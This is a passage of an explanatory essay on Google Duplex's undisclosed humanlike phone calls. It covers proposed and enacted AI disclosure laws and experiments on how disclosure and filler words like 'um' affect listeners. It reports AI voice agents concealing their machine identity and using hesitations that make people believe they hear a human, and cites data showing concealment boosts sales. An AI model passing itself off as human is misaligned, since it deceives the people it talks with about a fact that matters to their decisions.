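Google adopted disclosure though no law required it. Huffman and Fox told the Post that they were not thinking about legal considerations when they made the decision. Researchers and lawmakers have since produced several rules, which differ mainly in what triggers the duty to disclose. The salon call is a good test of these rules because the receptionist did not ask whether the caller was a machine and Duplex told her nothing false.

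Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had proposed the strictest rule two years before the keynote. He called it the Turing Red Flag, after an 1865 British law that required someone to walk with a red flag ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. Walsh's rule requires designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and it requires the systems to identify themselves at the start of every interaction. The salon call broke both requirements. The 2019 version of Duplex met the second but arguably not the first, since it still paused and said "um" like a person. Walsh's rule is the only one discussed here that would have restricted the voice as well as requiring disclosure.

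The Stanford researchers behind the shibboleth rule, including the linguist Christopher Potts and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California, proposed requiring an autonomous AI to identify itself whenever a person or another machine asked. It would respond with a cryptographic token, a piece of data meant to identify it unambiguously. The token would name the product and, for systems that learn, include a fingerprint of who has owned and trained the system. Unlike a spoken "I'm automated", the token could help investigators trace a harmful system.

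The Stanford article calls Walsh's proposal "very similar" to its own shibboleth rule, but the two give opposite results for the salon. Under the shibboleth rule, Duplex could have booked the haircut exactly as it did. People ask whether they are talking to a machine when they already suspect it, and Google had worked hard to prevent that suspicion. The rule therefore mainly protects listeners who are already wary. The article acknowledges that some cases might call for upfront disclosure but leaves the question open.

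They also described Duplex as a clear-cut case of an artificial agent, and expected hard cases to come later from hybrids of human and machine. The Irish-accented caller shows that hard cases already existed. The shibboleth rule would have imposed no duty on him, but someone who asked five minutes into a call whether the caller was a machine might get a truthful "no" from an operator who had just taken over from the software.

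### Laws in force

The Post mentioned two pending bills on bot disclosure, one in Congress and one in California. The California bill, SB 1001, became law in September 2018 and took effect in July 2019. State legislators had been considering it since February 2018, so the Duplex demonstration cannot have prompted it.

SB 1001 would not have required disclosure in the salon call. The law covers bots that communicate online, which it defines as on a public-facing website, application or social network, and it defines a bot as an automated online account. An ordinary phone call fits neither definition. Even without that limit, the law forbids only using a bot with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, for the purpose of deceiving that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A lawyer could argue about Google's intent,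 but the content of the call was true, since its purpose was to book a haircut for a client.

The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to what Tufekci wanted. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances, or to some uses in law enforcement. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

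Under the Act's timetable, this duty to inform people in a conversation has applied since 2 August 2026. In 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to meet Article 50's requirement to mark synthetic content, but it did not propose delaying this duty. A salon in Paris that received the keynote call today would be entitled to disclosure. Google could hardly argue that the caller was obviously a machine, since the keynote audience cheered because it sounded human. The duty applies whether or not the person asks, and whether or not Google meant to deceive. The Act would allow the "ums" as long as the disclosure was clear.

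American states have mostly written narrower rules. Utah's 2024 law, amended in 2025, generally requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to disclose it when someone clearly asks, which the receptionist in Google's demo did not do. Some licensed occupations have a stricter duty. Maine's 2025 law is broader because it covers spoken as well as written conversation and applies even if nobody asks. It forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they clearly notify the consumer.

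But the salon receptionist was not a consumer. She was at work, and the machine was calling on behalf of a customer, whereas consumer protection law generally assumes that the company with the machine is selling something to the person on the other end. A court might stretch Maine's law to cover her, but the law's wording makes that doubtful.

Federal rules on phone calls have a similar gap. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which enforces it, confirmed that this includes AI-generated voices. The law's main consent requirements apply to calls to mobile phones and homes, so they probably don't cover a call to a salon's landline. The Commission's rules also require artificial-voice messages to begin by stating who is responsible for the call. If that applies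 to a live conversation with a machine, Duplex should have named a responsible party instead of mentioning "a client", but it still would not have had to disclose that it was a machine.

In August 2024 the Commission proposed to close this gap by requiring callers to disclose at the start of the call that they are using an AI-generated voice. Its proposed definition covers outbound calls in which software processes natural language and produces speech, which describes Duplex well. This proposal fits the salon call better than the other American measures discussed here.

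### Recording and the excluded states

Recording raises a separate legal question, which may be the more awkward one for Google in the keynote calls. Bloomberg noted that several states, including California, Washington, Florida and Massachusetts, prohibit recording a phone call without everyone's consent. Google recorded both calls, and neither recording contains a notice. Nobody outside the company knows where the salon was or whether its staff had agreed beforehand to be recorded. In California, the answer might also depend on whether a conversation about a haircut counts as confidential, or on the kind of phone the salon used. A notice of recording would not have told the receptionist that the caller was a machine.

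In 2018 Google went beyond what the law required by announcing automation in every automated call, but Scientific American reported that Duplex mentioned recording only in states where the law required it. Huffman told Popular Science that states had already "decided how to handle" consent to recording and that Google would follow their laws and standard industry practice.

State law has also affected where Google makes calls. The seven states missing from the 2019 release were Indiana, Kentucky, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska and Texas. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company wanted to respect state and local laws. According to Google's help page, calls on behalf of customers are still unavailable in five of these states, all except Kentucky and Texas. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, likewise reports that the new Gemini calls are available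 in all but five states.

Laws against automated calls are a more likely reason for this list than recording law, since California, Washington, Florida and Massachusetts are not on it. Google has not said which laws it had in mind. Indiana and Minnesota, for example, restrict devices that dial a number and deliver a synthesized voice message, unless the recipient has agreed or a live operator first obtains consent. Legislators wrote those laws for telemarketing, long before Duplex. If they apply to a machine that converses, disclosure would not have been enough for the salon call, because a person would first have had to come on the line and ask for consent.

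## What experiments show about disclosure and filler words

Tufekci had objected both to Duplex's failure to disclose that it was automated and to its use of filler words. After May 2018, Google made Duplex announce that it was automated, but it still said "um". A field experiment in China later tested disclosure and filler words, separately and together. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to receive different versions of an automated phone call. Their design isolates the effect of hesitations and similar sounds, which Huffman's comparison with an early Duplex prototype could not do.

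### Calls to 11,000 truck drivers

The calls came from YunYou Freight, a platform that matches loads with truck drivers. In the sample calls in Xu and colleagues' online appendix, the machine asks whether the driver still runs a certain route, describes a load for that route and asks whether the driver can take it. If the driver asks about money, it says that someone will discuss the price later. Duplex's calls were fairly similar, since they also had a narrow task and offered business to the person who answered.

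The drivers fell into six groups. The control group heard a caller that introduced itself as the dispatcher and never said it was a machine. A disclosure group heard nearly the same script, but the caller began by calling itself "an AI customer service". Three groups heard more humanlike scripts without the disclosure. One script added interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", another added filler words such as "so, um" and "that, uh", and the third added both. The last group heard the interjections, the fillers and the disclosure. The two categories overlap, because the researchers counted "eh" and a plain "uh" as interjections.

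*Management Science* published the study in January 2026, but the calls took place at least three years earlier. By 14 December 2022, the platform had adopted the humanlike scripts and the researchers had follow-up data on them.

In the control group, about 85% of drivers responded, which apparently means they spoke to the caller instead of hanging up. About 35% showed some intention to accept the load. The table gives each group's difference from the control group in percentage points.

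| What the caller added | Response | Intention to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Fillers | +7.3 | +19.7 |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

The study's published abstract gives the main results as percentages, which are easy to misread. The "around 11%" fall in response after disclosure is 11.1 percentage points, from about 85% to 74%, or roughly 13% in relative terms. The gains of "over" 5.6% in response and 10.1% in intention are also in percentage points, and they match the results for the group that heard only interjections, which gained least. From a base of 35%, the gain in intention is more than a quarter in relative terms. The gain of over 24.9% in conversation length must be a relative change, since length is not a percentage.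 On the study's main measure of length, only the groups that heard fillers talked for significantly longer.

Disclosure alone lowered the share of drivers who responded, but it left the share who showed interest practically unchanged. The interest figures count every driver in a group, including those who never responded. Among the drivers who did respond, those who had heard the disclosure were 7.5 percentage points more likely to show interest, probably because most of the people who hung up on a machine would not have taken the load anyway. A company that looked only at the response rate would overestimate the harm from disclosure.

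Intention is also not the same as a completed order. The researchers graded intention as high, middle or low, and only about 2% of drivers were graded high. Most of the extra interest was graded middle.

After the experiment, YunYou Freight adopted the humanlike features. Xu and colleagues compared calls to 572 drivers before and after the change and found that response rose by 6.8 points and intention by 12.4. This follow-up had no control group, so other changes at the platform could explain part of the rise.

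### Fillers without a false belief

Among drivers who were told that a machine was calling, adding interjections and fillers raised response by about 13 points and intention by about 14. If those drivers understood the disclosure, the additions cannot have worked by making them think the caller was human. A designer could therefore want a machine to say "um" without wanting to deceive anyone, which supports what Google said about Duplex.

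Some of the drivers may not have understood that the caller was an AI, though. Right after disclosing it, the caller referred to itself as "the dispatcher", which a driver could easily take to mean a person. In the group that heard everything, the call opened with "Eh, that, uh", so the voice hesitated like a human before it disclosed that it was an AI. The appendix reports no check on what the drivers believed. Some must have noticed the disclosure, because it lowered response by 5.5 points compared with the same humanlike script without it. But the gain in intention could have come partly from drivers who missed it. The experiment makes it likely, but not certain, that fillers work on people who know they are talking to an AI.

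*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, an article from Xu's business school, UNC Kenan-Flagler, calls the combination "honest mimicry" and describes the benefit as similar with or without disclosure. This is accurate for intention, where the two groups did not differ significantly, but it overstates the benefit for response, where the disclosed call still did worse.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the humanlike features work by increasing trust. Their evidence is that drivers were 10.6 points more likely to share information about themselves when the caller used fillers, and 7.5 points more likely when it used fillers and interjections and had disclosed that it was an AI. The explanation is plausible, but drivers who stay on the line longer also have more chances to share information. If it is correct, it raises a different worry from Tufekci's, because hesitations may make people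 more forthcoming with a company's software even when it has told them that it is an AI.

None of this reveals what Google intended in the keynote calls, where the hesitations came without a disclosure.

### The cost of disclosure in other studies

An earlier experiment found a much stronger reaction to disclosure than the truck drivers showed. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation reduced purchase rates by more than 79.7%.

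This figure is relative, so if the undisclosed machine makes 100 sales, the same machine makes about 20 from the same number of calls with upfront disclosure. An inexperienced worker would make about 25. A one-sentence disclosure therefore made a machine that had matched the company's proficient staff perform slightly worse than a beginner. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and judged it to be less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was smaller when customers had prior experience with AI or when the disclosure came later in the call. But late disclosure is a poor remedy for deception, because the customer has already listened to most of the sales pitch believing the caller was human.

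Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues removed the voice and the sales pitch altogether. They had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Each person played at least 50 rounds with one partner, either another person or a bot running a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told half the players the truth about their partner and misled the rest. This produced a 2 × 2 design, in which what the partner was varied independently of what the player believed it to be:

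| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 players | 180 players |
| Partner was a bot | 160 players | 188 players |

The design separates how well a bot plays from how people treat one. Players cooperated slightly more with actual bots (46%) than with humans (41%), mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the rounds while the bots kept it steady. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less with a partner they believed to be a bot, whether or not it was one. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did from the second round onwards, whatever the partner had done so far. A bot that passed as human therefore got more cooperation than a human partner did, but it lost all of that advantage when players knew it was a bot.

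The researchers then tried to correct the bias without deceiving anyone. They told 190 more people that they were playing a bot and that the data suggested people were "better off if they treat the bot as if it were a human". These players behaved almost exactly like those who weren't given this advice. The main experiment ran from 2 December 2017 to 13 January 2018, so the later outcry over Duplex, which the paper cites, cannot have influenced the players.

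Not every study finds a penalty for disclosure. In *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (2024), Van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal had 194 people complain to a text chatbot about a cold, late and incorrect pizza. The chatbot was introduced to half as "Sara, a chatbot" and to the other half as "Sara". The disclosure had no significant effect on how humanlike people found it or on how strongly they felt the presence of another person.

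One reason is that few people took in the disclosure. Those who overlooked it could hardly be put off by it, but they weren't informed by it either. Only 24% of the disclosed group could pick out the introduction they had read, and 14% still thought they had been chatting with a human, compared with 27% of the other group. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the researchers excluded only ten people for failing to recall what they had been told about their partner.

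The situations also differed, because the pizza was fictitious and Sara gave everyone a full refund, whereas Luo's customers had to decide whether to spend their own money. Van der Goot and colleagues also measured impressions instead of purchases, and their sample was too small to detect a slight effect reliably. They cite earlier work in which disclosure reduced trust in a chatbot when the service was critical to the customer, but not when it was less critical, and increased trust when the chatbot failed to solve the problem. People who contact a company for help also have a reason to stay in the conversation, unlike people who pick up an unexpected call and can hang up.

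The truck-driver experiment is the closest match to Duplex's calls, so a moderate loss of conversations is a better guess for Duplex than a loss of four in five sales.

Disclosure can also help the person who hears it. In interviews before the pizza experiment, one participant told van der Goot and colleagues that knowing Sara was a chatbot meant there was no need to be polite or write complicated sentences. A busy receptionist might also welcome being able to skip the niceties, and disclosure addresses Novella's complaint about wasting patience on software.

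Even if disclosure greatly harmed the caller's results, that would not show that concealment is permissible. In the example of 100 sales, about 80 depended on the buyers not knowing something that would have changed their decision. A seller can count these as sales lost to disclosure, but they are also evidence that the fact mattered to the buyers, which is normally a reason to tell them. Concealment is easier to defend when people's prejudice hurts them too. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so those who distrusted a cooperative bot probably lost money. Whether a machine may hide what it is for someone's own benefit remains a moral question, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues leave it to the public to answer through a general policy. A finding that disclosure does the caller no harm would remove the practical excuse for silence, but it would not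 prove that silence is wrong.

### Telling a machine by ear

Disclosure would matter less if people could recognize a synthetic voice unaided. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested this ability with an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments of whether a clip was real or fake. The fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips overall but only 61.3% of those from commercial systems, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Unlike a receptionist taking a call, they could replay each clip and learned the right answer after every round.

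Other recent studies had similar results. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) concludes that unaided detection is unreliable and that training listeners improves it modestly.

How often synthetic speech passes as human depends on the type of voice. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) compared human recordings with two kinds of synthetic speech. Listeners labelled clones of particular people as human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, but the difference was not significant. They labelled generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular, as human only 41% of the time. The researchers had removed hesitations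 and breaths from all the clips, so listeners often took clones for human without hearing an "um".

Conversation is harder to fake than a single sentence. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine systems that hold spoken conversations, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds, and asked 397 others to judge whether the second speaker was human, collecting 2,968 judgments by September 2025. Listeners took the systems for human in only 7% to 31% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems understood nearly as well as a person, but flat intonation, excessive enthusiasm and the absence of fillers such as "um" helped give them away.

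If listeners treat a missing "um" as a sign of a machine, adding one makes a machine harder to recognize, which bears directly on Tufekci's charge. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) found that listeners also relied on fillers in a small study of imitation scam calls. The scripts for human and AI voices contained identical fillers, so the fillers could not help anyone tell the two apart. The 22 listeners still cited fillers and pauses to explain their judgments, and they classified only 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly. With so few listeners and clips, the exact figure means little, but the reliance on fillers fits the larger study. Whatever Google intended, an "um" from a machine that hasn't disclosed what it is probably does encourage listeners to believe they are hearing a person.

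These experiments probably overstate how well people would detect a machine on a real call. All of them asked listeners to look for machines, while the receptionist in 2018 had no reason to suspect one.

Suspicion can also lead people to reject real human voices. In the 2021 version of Müller and Choong's game, players correctly accepted 72.7% of the real recordings. In the new version they accepted only 64.1%, although they were about as good at catching fakes as before. Some of the real recordings came from newer collections, which may account for part of the drop. But Lavan and colleagues found a similar effect using the same recordings of 40 human voices throughout. Listeners labelled these voices as human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the other clips were convincing clones. Disbelief of real speakers is the kind of harm to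 honest people that Tufekci described in her 2019 essay.
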